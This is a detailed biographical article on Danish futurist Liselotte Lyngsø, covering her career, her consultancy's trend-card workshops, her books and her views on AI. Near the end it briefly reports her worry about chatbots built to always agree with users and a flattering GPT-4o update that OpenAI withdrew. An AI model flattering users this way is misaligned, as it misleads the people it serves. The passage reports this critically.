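# Liselotte Lyngsø, Danish futurist: a professional biography

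## Education and early career, from Oxford to the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies

Liselotte Lyngsø (born 1970) is a Danish futurist who runs Future Navigator, the Copenhagen consultancy she founded with Anne Skare Nielsen. Earlier in her career, she was director of research at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS), an independent think tank. She is known in Denmark for her talks, media comment and advisory posts. According to Future Navigator, she is a keynote speaker and moderator, hosts the podcast *Supertrends* and sits on the Danish government's expert council on public mobility.

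Most published information about her life before the consultancy comes from short biographies that she or her firm appear to have supplied to conference organisers and speaker agencies. The texts borrow from one another. For example, the phrase "one of the most inspiring and enthusiastic persons you will ever meet" appears in both Future Navigator's *Liselotte Lyngsø*, an older page from her own firm, and the profile on the website Transition World. Five biographies that agree on a fact should therefore count as roughly one source, and a document from an independent source is stronger evidence than all five.

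### What a futurist does

Lyngsø's occupation in Danish is *fremtidsforsker*, literally "future researcher", a title anyone may legally use. Futurists work in futures studies. *Using The Future* (2025), by the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, defines the field as the systematic exploration of "possible, probable, and preferred futures" and of the myths and worldviews beneath them. Foresight is the same work applied to the decisions of a particular company or government. It aims to keep several plausible futures in view and to understand the forces behind them; the institute's *Foresight* denies that prediction is the aim. In Eva Sylwester's *The Future of Work, Relationships and the Metaverse*, Lyngsø says she tries to "polish the window" so that decision-makers can see more clearly.

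Futurists work mainly with scenarios, which people often mistake for forecasts. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, and its writers do not claim that it will happen. A forecaster picks the outcome that looks most likely, perhaps with a number that can later be checked against events. *Scenarios Europe 2010* (Bertrand, Michalski and Pench, 1999), which came from the first office where Lyngsø worked, set out five futures for Europe and attached no probability to any of them.

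In the first scenario, "Triumphant Markets", a narrator looks back from about 2010. American productivity took off in 2002–03, European voters lost faith in the welfare state, and between 2003 and 2005 they elected a new generation of politicians who dismantled much of it. Unemployment has fallen steeply, but there is a new class of working poor, and big infrastructure projects are stalled for lack of public money. The scenarios were not predictions. An official could use them to consider how a policy, such as one on transport, would fare in each of the five.

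People who write scenarios are hard to grade because a scenario, unlike a forecast, cannot strictly speaking turn out wrong. The fair test is whether planners who read the scenarios went on to make better decisions, which is much harder to measure than how often forecasts are right.

### Oxford and Brussels

Lyngsø holds an M.Phil., a postgraduate master's degree, in Economics and Politics from St Antony's College, Oxford. The only source for the year is *Liselotte Lyngsø, M.Phil*, a profile from the Lifeboat Foundation, which she advises. It dates the degree to 1995, when she was 24 or 25. The biographies do not mention her first degree.

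The first of these was in the Forward Studies Unit of the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union. The Commission set up the unit in 1989 and had it report directly to the Commission's President, according to *Europe 2010* (1999), an article in the French journal *Futuribles*. The unit worked as an in-house think tank, and *Scenarios Europe 2010* was one of its larger projects.

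A July 1999 paper that Lyngsø did not write confirms that she was in the unit. In its acknowledgements, Bertrand and colleagues thank "all the trainees who gave a helping hand at some stage" and list eight names, including hers. Her biographies state that she worked there but omit that she was a trainee.

The unit was a good place to learn futures work. It launched the project at the beginning of 1997 and spent about two years on it. Civil servants from different Commission departments met in working groups and shared what they knew through structured brainstorming. The unit's staff then merged the results step by step into whole scenarios. The unit also studied slow trends that it regarded as more or less settled up to 2010.

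Bertrand and colleagues left out a "trend scenario", a plain continuation of the present, because they thought other futures would provoke more thought. They gave every scenario good and bad sides and told each one as a story, hoping readers would feel the consequences. They also wanted to spread a "future culture" among officials who seldom looked beyond their own policy area. Much of this resembles what Lyngsø later sold to companies, although nobody has recorded which part of the project she helped with.

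### The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies

According to her Future Navigator and Transition World biographies, Lyngsø then spent eight years as director of research at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS). This was the longest of her early posts and the one that best supports the title of futurist.

Thorkil Kristensen founded the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies in 1969. He was an economist who had served as Danish finance minister and then as the first Secretary-General of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Several Danish organisations joined him because they wanted a better basis for their decisions. (The preface to *The World 2040*, published by the institute, dates the institute's 35th anniversary to January 2005, which would put the founding in about 1970.) The institute drew on the ideas of Herman Kahn, the American military strategist who made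 scenarios famous, and Pierre Wack, who adapted them for business planning at Shell.

The World Economic Forum's *Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies* describes the institute as an independent, not-for-profit membership organisation whose methods range from statistical analysis to "more subjective emotional factors". It belongs to no university or ministry. Its money comes from members and from clients who commission projects, and more recently it has also asked for donations, as on its page *Support us and help shape a better future*. Members also help to govern it. A list of its council, reposted on Michel Saloff-Coste's blog in *Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies*, includes a senior vice president of Grundfos, the Danish pump manufacturer. The institute is therefore independent in the sense that no single owner controls it, but it still depends largely on funding from the kind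 of organisation it advises.

Carsten Beck's *Fire scenarier for fremtidens samfund og miljø* (2001) is an example of the client work. It presents four scenarios for Danish society and its environment. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency paid for the study from its research budget and published it with a standard notice that publication did not necessarily mean agreement.

Beck's name is on that report. Lyngsø's own output from these years is much harder to trace. Her biographies give her title and length of service but describe no projects, and no report or press quotation from the period has surfaced that shows what she was working on. The closest clue is a study of family life and work from 2000. *Working Families*, a notice of the study published by Futuribles, credits it to the institute and not to any individual. The subject is close to that of *The Future Family*, which Future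 Navigator lists among her books, but the institute had a broad programme and could have given the study to any of its staff.

Lyngsø probably joined the institute as a researcher and later became director of research, and the eight years attributed to that post probably cover her whole time there. It would be odd for a think tank to make a recent trainee its director of research and keep her in the post for eight years. Rolf Jensen, who wrote the institute's best-known book, *The Dream Society*, ran CIFS until 2000, and Johan Peter Paludan ran it from 2001 to 2004. She would have worked under one or both of them.

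### IKEA and Fahrenheit 212

According to Future Navigator, Lyngsø worked in IKEA's "Scenario Unit in Malmö", Sweden. An older Future Navigator biography calls the unit a scenario planning division, and Transition World describes her as IKEA's in-house futurist. None of these accounts explains what the unit produced.

A later example, in which Lyngsø had no known part, makes it easier to see why a furniture company would want scenarios. DIY International's *Life at Home Report shows future scenarios* (2024) covers three scenarios that IKEA published about homes in 2030, which the article also calls predictions. In "Home on the Go", people move constantly and need homes they can adapt heavily to themselves. The other two are "Resilient Communities" and "A Nurtured Home". Such scenarios are useful to a retailer that must decide years ahead what to design, since people who move all the time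 need different sofas from people who stay put.

Geoff Vuleta, a former managing director of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi in New Zealand, created Fahrenheit 212 in Auckland under Saatchi's ownership and then established it in New York. According to NZEDGE's *Boiling Point*, the firm is named after the boiling point of water, where one degree makes all the difference. It started with a client's existing brands and assets, looked for gaps in the market, and researched and prototyped products to fill them. For the drinks company Diageo, it developed a range of Smirnoff iced-tea drinks.

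Fahrenheit 212 worked on the idea that creative people and financial analysts fail when they work apart. Vuleta called the combination "Money & Magic". According to TIGER 21's *Geoff Vuleta*, he also made more than half of the firm's potential fees depend on a project reaching agreed commercial milestones. This work was quite different from foresight, because the firm had to deliver something the client could sell rather than help the client think about a distant decade.

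Sources differ on Lyngsø's rank there. Future Navigator lists her as managing director, and the Lifeboat Foundation lists her as former chief executive. *Biographies*, published by the DECT Forum, a wireless-industry association, for its 2022 conference, lists her as a director. Vuleta founded the company and was its chief executive when its managers bought it from Saatchi, so Lyngsø most likely headed a regional office. Her biographies do not say where that office was.

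### The problem of the dates

None of these biographies gives a year for any of the four posts. Future Navigator has a firm founding date of 2003, and the sequence of posts does not fit before then.

If Lyngsø's eight years at CIFS began in the summer of 1995, when she took her degree and left Oxford, they would have ended in 2003, leaving no room for Brussels, IKEA or Fahrenheit 212. The Commission's paper makes the dates even harder to reconcile, because the project she helped with began in early 1997 and went to print in July 1999, which puts her traineeship in or very near those years. If the eight years at CIFS came afterwards, they ended between 2005 and 2007.

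Her biographies describe Fahrenheit 212 as a Saatchi company, and TIGER 21 dates its separation from Saatchi to 2006, which also limits how late she could have worked there. This chronology cannot be right as it stands. On a strict reading, she would have had to leave CIFS in 2005 at the earliest, work for IKEA, and then run Fahrenheit 212, all within about a year, when her own consultancy was already two years old.

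Overlapping posts would explain much of this, and IKEA is the most likely case. The Lifeboat Foundation lists IKEA, along with Bayer and Johnson & Johnson, among the organisations for which Lyngsø has consulted. What her other biographies treat as a job may therefore have been an assignment or a part-time arrangement that she combined with work in Copenhagen, which is close enough to Malmö for her to do both. This could also explain why the biographies disagree on when she worked for IKEA. The older one from Future Navigator places it before Fahrenheit 212, while *Liselotte Lyngsø*, a speaker profile on fellow futurist Gerd Leonhard's website, places it after.

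Alternatively, Future Navigator may have existed for some years before Lyngsø worked there full time. According to the DECT Forum, she joined the consultancy directly from Fahrenheit 212, which would fit a move around 2006, when Saatchi gave up that company. But this still leaves very little time for IKEA and Fahrenheit 212, unless she left CIFS earlier than an eight-year stay there would allow.

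Alternatively, "eight years" may loosely cover the whole period from her graduation in 1995 to the founding of the firm in 2003, including the months in Brussels. That interval is exactly eight years, which suggests this reading, though it could be a coincidence. Lyngsø's own counts of her experience do not settle the question. In *10 lessons for the future that you will learn during Covid-19*, an article from the pandemic, she says she has been a futurist for more than 20 years, which points to a start in the late 1990s and fits every version.

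The most likely explanation seems to be some overlap combined with some rounding. A dated press notice of her leaving CIFS or joining Fahrenheit 212 would test this, but none has turned up. An entry in the Danish company register would help less, because it could date the consultancy without showing when Lyngsø gave up her other work. The order of her early posts after Brussels and the years she spent in each remain uncertain.

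## Future Navigator, the consultancy she founded with Anne Skare Nielsen

Future Navigator dates its founding to 2003, although Lyngsø's other posts would have left her little time to start a firm that year. The company's *About us* page gives the date but doesn't name a founder. Lyngsø's current biography on the site credits her alone, stating that "In 2003, she founded Future Navigator." An older biography on the same site gives her title as "Founding Partner", which implies at least one other partner.

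The other partner was Anne Skare Nielsen, also a futurist. A conference brochure, *Future Executive Meeting 2020*, introduces her as co-founder of Future Navigator and of a second company, Universal Futurist. Women Economic Forum's *Anne Skare Nielsen* calls her "Owner Future Navigator" in its heading but a partner in its text. Speakers usually supply their own introductions, so each woman is probably the source of her own credit. Still, the accounts are broadly consistent. The two women founded the firm as partners, and Lyngsø, who stayed, now uses the title "founder" without mentioning Nielsen. How they divided the ownership is unknown.

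Nielsen was born in 1971 and has a degree in biology and political science, according to Future Navigator's *Anne Skare Nielsen*, a profile from her time as partner. She has had her own science programme on national television and is a former member of Denmark's council of ethics. The profile describes her aim at the firm as winning the Nobel Peace Prize "by transforming journalism, politics and education". Her favourite projects include work on news journalism for the public broadcaster DR and "secret stuff" for IKEA.

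Nielsen was still a partner in January 2017, when she collected material for a conference at the brewer Royal Unibrew. By 2020 she was chief futurist at Universal Futurist. One summary of her career lists her as founding partner of Future Navigator from 2003 to 2019, which fits both dates. She was using the title of chief futurist in 2024, when she presented slides on work, health and crafts in *Hvad siger fremtiden?* (Nielsen, 2024). Neither woman appears to have publicly explained why they parted.

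The firm seems to have taken on new people at about the same time. Future Navigator's *Futuregraphic* lists pages on the firm's site, apparently newest first. Profiles of three team members, Peter Svarre, Noa Redington and Sara Wesche, appear between items from July 2019 and September 2020.

### What the firm sells

Future Navigator sells talks, workshops and training. Its *We can predict the future* lists keynotes, courses, scenario building, games and digital training modules. Most of this work uses trend cards, each with a picture, a short title and a couple of lines of text about one change that may be coming. Clients can order their own deck for strategy meetings, teaching or scenario planning. An order typically takes two to three weeks, according to the company's *Tailor-Made TrendCards*.

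The firm also keeps its own research on such cards, and its *Trendcard Database* states, "We don't do reports". The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, by contrast, published its scenarios for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency as a study. Cards are quicker to read and easier to argue over, but they give outsiders much less to check.

Future Navigator also uses the word "predict" much more readily than the institute, and claims that it can predict the future and teach others to do so. Its *Trendspotting* divides trends into hard ones, which are certain to happen, and soft ones, which are possibilities or challenges, and limits prediction to the hard ones. Its example of a hard trend is that more people are living longer, which is a safe forecast. But the same card adds that "old is nothing but bad software", which is not certain, and a reader could easily take this to be as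 safe as the first statement.

Future Navigator's *What are Future Studies* describes the firm's work as both art and science. It calls the work science because the firm uses research, statistics and data systematically, and "especially" because most of the work can be turned into social value. The last reason is a poor one, since a method can be useful without being scientific. The firm also argues that Columbus would probably never have left if he had needed an evidence-based estimate of his chances. Columbus did give his backers an estimate of the distance to Asia, but it was far too short.

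The firm's comparison of itself to a driving instructor is more convincing, since it emphasises courses. It teaches people to handle the future and leaves them to choose where to go. Future Navigator's *Navigate the Future* advertises a two-day master class in Copenhagen for €1,350, with no more than ten participants. They practise spotting trends, placing them on a timeline and communicating the results. The class ends with a "Futurist Graduation" and a certificate, and participants can then call themselves futurists because the title is not protected. Matt O'Neill, managing director of Modcomms, says he has had seven "futurist" clients since taking the firm's workshop.

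Future Navigator's earlier and much cheaper course, *The 30 Day Crash Course*, offered online training in trendspotting for €75. A private one-day workshop, which taught companies the same skills in person, cost €12,000 plus expenses.

Master-class participants also learn to make a "futuregraphic", a one-page picture of a future the client wants to reach. The client first describes the present and sorts the relevant trends into hard and soft. It then chooses a future date, pictures itself creating "fantastic value" then, and works out which new skills and products it would need to get there. A futuregraphic starts from success, whereas every future in *Scenarios Europe 2010*, the European Commission project on which Lyngsø was a trainee, had good and bad sides. The exercise should help a management team agree on a goal, but it is a weak test of whether the plan would survive bad luck.

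### How a trendspotting workshop runs

Before participants meet, the firm invites each of them to identify a "game changer", a movement, change or event that could badly shake the organisation, rather than a problem it already has. Each participant emails the firm a picture with a catchy title and two lines of text.

A good card describes the trend neutrally, "like a wave that is coming", so that the group can combine it with other cards and discuss what it means. A card should not judge the trend, ask a question or show a photograph of its author.

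The firm then designs the deck. According to Future Navigator's *Interactive Keynotes and Workshops*, the firm looks at the trends the participants missed as well as those they sent in, so that the deck also covers their blind spots and taboos. The futurist's own knowledge probably matters most at this stage, because without it the deck would mainly repeat the participants' ideas.

Participants can sort the finished cards on their phones. In the app, which Future Navigator's *The Trendnavigator* describes, they swipe each card in one of four directions:

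- Right for a hard trend, which they believe will happen and will affect them.
- Left for a soft trend, which interests or annoys them but whose effect they cannot yet see.
- Up for a "vision trend", which they want to happen and which will not happen by itself.
- Down for a trend they choose to drop.

Each participant also picks one card as a personal game changer. The futurist builds the presentation around the best trends, and at the meeting the group uses the cards to write scenarios or discuss dilemmas. Afterwards the client receives the deck and a "trendmapping report".

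Lyngsø led a workshop of this type for Coloplast, a Danish maker of ostomy bags and other medical products, as part of its Northern Lights Day. The invitation, Future Navigator's *Spot the future & train now!*, has no year, but its deadline is Friday 30 September, and the firm's site lists the Northern Lights page above an item from September 2020, so the workshop almost certainly took place in 2022.

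Participants were invited to send in cards on trends or developments they saw as transformative for the labour market and healthcare. Each title had to describe a movement from one thing to another, such as "From products to service". One sample card, "From words to visualization", was based on the idea that a generation raised on Snapchat and YouTube would not read long written instructions. If so, Coloplast might have to replace leaflets with films to teach customers how to use its products at home. The group was to map the participants' cards live on 10 October. What Coloplast did with the results is not public.

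Lyngsø used almost the same invitation for what appears to be the National Food Institute at the Technical University of Denmark, with "dtufood" as the app login. Future Navigator's *Looking to the future* includes sample cards from named contributors. In his card, "From funding to crowd funding", Jeffrey Edward Skiby predicted that research money would move away from large funding organisations, though they still pay for most research.

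That card is a useful check on the Coloplast invitation's reassurance to participants that "you can't be wrong as the future does not exist yet". The line may well encourage shy people to contribute, but it is hard to reconcile with the firm's promise to teach prediction, because people can be wrong about the future even though they only find out later.

The sorting has a similar weakness. The firm defines a hard trend as one that is certain to happen, but the app counts a card as hard when a participant believes it will happen. The combined swipes therefore measure the participants' opinions, and a whole management team can agree and be wrong. The result could still help a manager who did not know the team was evenly split. The conversation that follows is probably more useful to most clients than the forecast.

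### Clients

Future Navigator's *Happy Clients* lists nearly 60 organisations and company divisions, including the BBC, Microsoft, Novo Nordisk, Danske Bank, Vestas and four parts of IKEA. Much of the list is old. It includes StatoilHydro, a name the Norwegian oil company dropped in 2009, and Sybase, the software company SAP bought in 2010. For recent clients, Lyngsø's current biography lists New Zealand's Ministry of Transport, the motoring federation FIA, the American insurer Liberty Mutual, Datacenter Forum and the business magazine *Fast Company*.

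A name on such a list can represent a long project or a single talk. More detail is available for some clients. Future Navigator's *Royal Unibrew Commercial Executive Conference* contains the instructions for Nielsen's session at the brewer, which used the same card format that Lyngsø used for Coloplast. Future Navigator's *UN Global Compact* is part of a crash course that Nielsen gave for the United Nations' responsible-business initiative.

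| Client | Futurist | Evidence on the firm's site | Named endorsement from the client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | Nielsen, at least in part | Testimonial from its head of news | Yes |
| Nordic Waterproofing | Not stated | Testimonial from its head of human resources | Yes |
| Coloplast | Lyngsø | Workshop invitation, probably 2022 | No |
| National Food Institute (apparently) | Lyngsø | Invitation with cards by named contributors | No |
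| Royal Unibrew | Nielsen | Conference invitation, cards due January 2017 | No |
| UN Global Compact | Nielsen | Course material, year not given | No |

Future Navigator also published the two endorsements itself, so they are weaker evidence than statements on clients' own sites would be. Ulrik Haagerup, then head of news at DR, credits the firm with helping to inspire constructive journalism, in which reporters cover possible solutions as well as problems. Nielsen lists this project first among her favourites, so the credit may be more hers than Lyngsø's.

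Birger Svenning Jensen of Nordic Waterproofing writes that, with Future Navigator's help, his company went from nowhere to number 15 on a list of great places to work within a year. The placing could be checked against the old rankings, but it would be much harder to establish how much the firm contributed to the rise.

### The firm in 2026

In July 2026 the firm's site listed a team of four: Lyngsø, Louise Fredbo-Nielsen, Noa Redington and Peter Svarre. Future Navigator's *Peter Svarre* gives his title as "Chief Future Coach". He is a former marketing director at the electronics company Bang & Olufsen and has written a Danish book on the consequences of artificial intelligence. Redington spent more than seven years as an adviser to the former prime minister Helle Thorning-Schmidt, according to Future Navigator's *Noa Redington*. The firm also includes his praise for its templates among the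 comments from satisfied customers of its master class, without identifying him as a colleague. He may have taken the course before he joined. Fredbo-Nielsen has been in charge of the interns, whom the firm calls "praktikanti", a play on "Illuminati".

It is unclear how many of the four work there full time. The firm's five stated principles suggest little interest in growth. They start with "Have fun", go on to "Enjoy economic freedom" and time for family and friends, and end with "Make the world a better place".

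Lyngsø's current title is founder. The Lifeboat Foundation lists her as managing partner and managing director, and she was still "Founding Partner" in the Coloplast invitation, some years after Nielsen left. She is the person clients deal with. The firm's contact details are her phone number and email address, and its post goes to her at Linnésgade 25 in central Copenhagen, where the master class also takes place.

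That master class is the only activity with a 2026 date. The firm advertised it for 21 and 28 August but reserved the right to move or cancel the dates, and no report of the course has turned up. The newest article on the firm's site, *The Future of Work with AI*, dates from 11 February 2025 and was still at the top of the archive in August 2026. Some of the sales pages are much older, and one still lists a course as "coming Spring 2016". The firm may still be busy, because it earns its living from talks and workshops, which it can give without updating its website.

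## Books, talks and media work, and what she says about AI

Lyngsø's older biographies call her the author of several bestsellers, but the book titles they list vary. The table compares an older Future Navigator profile, her Transition World profile and the current Future Navigator profile, which more cautiously calls her "author or co-author".

| Title | Older Future Navigator profile | Transition World | Current Future Navigator profile |
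|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dream Society* | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| *Future F@milia* (*The Future Family*) | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| *En linedans fra idé til succes* (*A Tightrope Walk from Idea to Success*) | One entry with the title below | One entry with the title below | Listed separately |
| *Don't Be a Bore, Explore* | One entry with the title above | One entry with the title above | Listed separately |
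| *This Is What Work Will Look Like in 2100* | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| *Aftershocks and Opportunities* | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

### The books

Lyngsø did not write *The Dream Society*, the best-known title in the table. The Texas A&M University library's record for *The dream society* (1999) lists Rolf Jensen as the main author and does not mention her. Library and Archives Canada's *Rolf Jensen* also lists him as the author.

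Lyngsø may have helped with Jensen's book. According to *The Dream Society*, an October 2000 review in Nordic Labour Journal, the book began when a client asked Jensen what would follow the information society and he had no answer. Large parts of the institute eventually helped find one, and Lyngsø could have arrived from Brussels in time to take part. But helping with a director's book would not make her its author, so her current profile is right to leave it out.

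Lyngsø's later ideas resemble Jensen's argument. He held that companies could no longer compete on price and quality alone and that their goods needed a story. Free-range eggs had won half the Danish market although they cost 10–15% more, and the reviewer adds that they were no better than other eggs. Jensen thought that machines might automate most intellectual work within a few decades, which would leave feelings as the main source of value. He describes a better balance "between the brain and the heart" in *Jensen, Rolf*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website. The reviewer enjoyed the book but found most of it anecdotal. In it, Jensen predicted that legends and sagas would be Greenland's main export in 2025, but the main export is still fish.

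*Future F@milia* is almost certainly the book that the current profile calls *The Future Family*. No library record for it has turned up. The @ sign suggests a date around 2000, when CIFS published its study of family life and work, so the title may refer to that study or to a book based on it.

It is unclear whether the tightrope book and *Don't Be a Bore, Explore* are one book or two. Both older lists join the titles with a slash, as if they were the Danish and English names of one book. The titles are not translations of each other, which suggests two books. The current profile lists them separately, but whoever wrote it could have split the old entry in two. A copy of either book would show which is right, but searches for a library record of the Danish title found nothing.

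*This Is What Work Will Look Like in 2100* is an article, not a book. Elsewhere on its site, Future Navigator says that it appeared in *Fast Company* and that Lyngsø discusses in it how people will work alongside machines.

Lyngsø's own contribution is easiest to identify in *Aftershocks and Opportunities*, a collection about life after the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Future Navigator, the book contains work by twenty-five futurists and was published by Fast Future, a British foresight business. Lyngsø wrote one chapter, "A Laboratory for the Future", about the pandemic as a chance to experiment with new ways of living.

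Lyngsø used the same image in her pandemic article, where she set out the argument in ten parts. Lockdown had forced people to try remote work, online teaching and home health care all at once, and she wanted them to learn from the results. She thought remote work would succeed only if colleagues became better at giving each other feedback, because a score out of ten gives no information on questions nobody asked. She also expected people to monitor their own health much more, and asked whether they should tell an employer when a smartwatch predicts a cold.

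### Talks, podcast and press

Lyngsø is better known as a speaker than as an author. Her firm advertises two keynotes as her most popular. "How to Win and Lose the Employees of the Future" is about attracting staff from six generations at once. "Super Intelligence – Unlocking the Human Potential" covers AI along with war, demographics and the economy. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, but Lyngsø's subtitle refers to what people can do with AI's help. The talk's description includes a warning that the audience can lose "everything" and advice to be prepared and curious.

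In many of her talks, Lyngsø describes what she calls the Precision Age. Jensen placed his dream society after the agricultural, industrial and information societies. Lyngsø keeps his first three stages but replaces the fourth with the Precision Age, in which data lets people use exactly as much of something as they need. A building would heat the person in it rather than the whole space, and a farmer would spread only the fertiliser the crop can absorb.

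She applies the idea to people as well. Future Navigator summarises an article from around 2021 on digital money, in which a customer wants to spend 500,000 kroner on a new knee. A "well-being account", built on data from other people's lives, might recommend that he go to the gym three times a week, spend more time with his wife and get a dog. Averages from other people's lives seem a poor guide to how much his knee hurts. The saving on heating and fertiliser is easier to defend, because nobody has to give up a private decision to get it.

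Lyngsø also hosts the podcast *Supertrends*, about technologies that may change how people live. The speaker profile on Gerd Leonhard's website says she co-founded the SuperTrends Institute, which it describes as a home for futurists from around the world. Her firm's current profile mentions the podcast but not the institute, and it is unclear what the institute has produced or what her role there is now.

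The outline of her press work is easier to confirm than the details. She has spoken on *The Naked Scientists*, a BBC radio programme, and on two episodes of *The Future of X*, a podcast from the American media company OZY. In Denmark she has given forecasts to the business daily *Børsen* and the magazine *Woman*. Future Navigator's blog summarises most of these appearances, and Future Navigator claims in its current profile that "hundreds" of articles and posts cite her. The blog also mentions a podcast in which she talks about predicting Brexit, but it doesn't provide a statement from before the June 2016 referendum, which would be needed to judge that forecast.

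The current profile also includes the claim that she "has been named one of the world's 14 most influential futurists", but not who named her or when. Three searches found no such ranking, and the claim is missing from her older profiles and from the one on Leonhard's site. Fourteen is an unusual number for a formal ranking, so the source may have been a magazine article or blog post that listed fourteen futurists. Unless the list is found, the claim is not reliable evidence of her influence.

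### AI as a helper

Lyngsø mainly expects AI to take over routine work and leave people more time for each other. In her best example, from a 2024 talk at Datacenter Forum that Future Navigator describes, Danish social workers let AI handle their paperwork so they can concentrate on the people in front of them. While a social worker talks to a child about life at home, an AI system in the background helps make sure she asks the right questions.

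The part about paperwork is convincing. The rest is less convincing, because knowing what to ask a frightened child is a large part of a social worker's skill, and a wrong question could do real harm. The account does not name the municipality or report how the children fared.

She had held this view for several years before the talk. In or around 2019, she argued on *The Naked Scientists* and *The Future of X* that people should stop competing with machines and become better at being human. This included being lazy and irritable, since a person who hates a chore has a reason to invent a way around it. In a 2020 article on future jobs, she wrote that machines could not supply empathy, curiosity or ethics.

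Her second argument against predictions of mass unemployment is that better technology raises people's expectations faster than automation can meet them. In a panel debate on automation, which Future Navigator summarises, she compared demand for work to the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. She argued that sensors showing when an elderly person needs water or exercise, for example, create more work for carers. She accepts that workers may lose their jobs before new ones appear, and proposes "just in time" education, in which people learn a skill when they need it.

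The argument works only if the new tasks still need people, and Lyngsø's own examples cast doubt on that. At Datacenter Forum she introduced Elsie, a sales bot that contacts potential clients on LinkedIn, chats with them about conferences they have attended and books meetings while the human salesperson sleeps. If a bot can do this friendly part of the job well, human contact is less safe from automation than Lyngsø assumed in 2020. Some jobs may survive because customers prefer a person, but that is a different argument from saying that machines can't do the work.

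Lyngsø also expects people to have an AI "bodyguard". Future Navigator's *AI: The Coworker We Never Knew We Couldn't Live Without*, a post published between late 2022 and 2024, describes it as providing real-time warnings, encouragement, security and advice. The post draws on a report by the Indian technology company TCS, which consulted her and other experts. She predicted that journalism, marketing, sales and teaching would benefit greatly from AI.

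In a survey included in the same post, 60% of respondents said the company should own an AI coworker, and 40% preferred workers to bring their own. In February 2025 Future Navigator was describing assistants that listen to people's work habits, analyse their behaviour and suggest improvements. Ownership matters a good deal for the bodyguard idea, because such an assistant could protect an employee who owns it, but an employer who owns it could just as easily use it for constant supervision. Lyngsø has not made clear in her published remarks which of these she has in mind.

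Her hopes for Denmark are more general. At Datacenter Forum she presented the country as a possible global hub for AI, arguing that the Nordic region brings a fresh perspective and could lead on sustainability, a welcome message for an audience from the data-centre industry. In its summary, her firm also mentions greener and more ethical AI, and concedes that nobody has yet found the perfect pricing model. The summary gives no date for Denmark becoming a hub and no criteria for what would count as one, so the forecast is nearly impossible to prove wrong.

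### Her warnings

Lyngsø is optimistic about AI, but she has given some specific warnings. On 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she spoke to the British Chamber of Commerce for Luxembourg. According to chamber member Keith Amoss, writing in the Luxembourg magazine Delano (2022), she warned that deepfakes, lifelike videos that imitate the faces and voices of famous people, could lead to more scams and fake news. Deepfakes were already a known danger, and it grew as she expected. In early 2024, fraudsters used a video call with faked colleagues to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

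She told the same audience that societies should democratise technology, so that people decide together what they want instead of drifting into a dystopia. She did not explain how they would make such decisions, at least in Amoss's account.

Earlier that year, in Sylwester's *Looking into the Future of Work, Relationships and the Metaverse* (2022), she said that AI "repeats the patterns that we already have in society", so a biased society will get more bias. This is in tension with her remark in the automation debate that "technology is neutral". A system that has learned old prejudices is not neutral when an employer uses it to sort job applications, even if nobody meant any harm. The remark about neutrality makes more sense as advice to take responsibility for how people use technology.

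Lyngsø's most original warning came earlier, in her 2020 pandemic article. She worried about chatbots "designed to always support our existing viewpoints", which she thought would make people blunt and self-centred. Researchers now call this tendency sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Lyngsø saw the problem early, but unfortunately she spends little time on it in her later talks.

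In a 2022 blog post about a Law Society project she contributed to, her firm pointed to the lack of a clear ethical framework for AI and raised questions of liability. No statement by Lyngsø herself on AI regulation, or on people losing control of AI systems, was found.

### The 43% and 17% figures

According to her firm's account of the 2024 talk, Lyngsø said that AI makes young workers 43% more efficient and experienced employees 17% more efficient. The account gives no source, but both numbers match results from an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). This is unlikely to be a coincidence.

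The experiment involved 758 consultants. Each first completed a task without AI, and the researchers used the scores to divide them into below-average and above-average performers. Some then worked with GPT-4 on realistic consulting tasks, such as developing ideas for a new product. Compared with their own earlier scores, the below-average group improved by 43% and the above-average group by 17%.

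The figures are real but mislabelled. The researchers grouped people by performance, not by age or experience, so a weak consultant may be a veteran. The percentages also measure the quality of the work, whereas "efficiency" suggests speed. The firm's account leaves out that consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to reach the correct answer on a task the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond GPT-4's abilities.

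Lyngsø may not have made the mistake herself, since her firm's summaries sometimes make her claims stronger. In Amoss's report of the Luxembourg talk, for example, people will hug, taste and smell in virtual reality "at some point", but in Future Navigator's version this will happen "soon". A recording of the 2024 talk would show who changed the labels.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), a later study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, did compare workers by experience. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled gained only a little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. This supports Lyngsø's broader point that beginners gain more, but not a 17% gain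 for veterans. The assistant was far weaker than current models, so the study is a better guide to who benefits than to how much they benefit.

### The AI butler

Lyngsø gave *Woman* a list of forecasts for 2025. One was headed "Everyone gets a butler". According to Future Navigator's account, it predicted that AI would become a "life-strategic partner" that studied people's routines and helped with everything from meetings to holidays. Another forecast was that AI would move from dialogue to action.

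The second forecast was better. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use websites on a person's behalf, though at first only to American subscribers on its most expensive plan. In July 2025 the company launched ChatGPT agent for paying subscribers. It could browse websites, read a connected email account or calendar and fill an online shopping basket, and it asked for permission before buying anything.

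ChatGPT agent was still some way from a butler. It worked on tasks its user set, whereas the assistant Lyngsø forecast would study a person's routines and plan around them. She had the direction right for 2025, but "everyone" was a large exaggeration because the product required a paid subscription.

Her prediction in the article about digital money had a longer deadline. She expected that within five years, or by about 2026, a chatbot like Apple's Siri would listen in, understand what a shopper needed and choose the right app or loyalty card without any typing. ChatGPT agent could do part of this, but only after its user asked. An assistant that listens at the till and picks the loyalty card unasked is still not part of ordinary shopping.

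## Government committee, EU cybersecurity work and board seats

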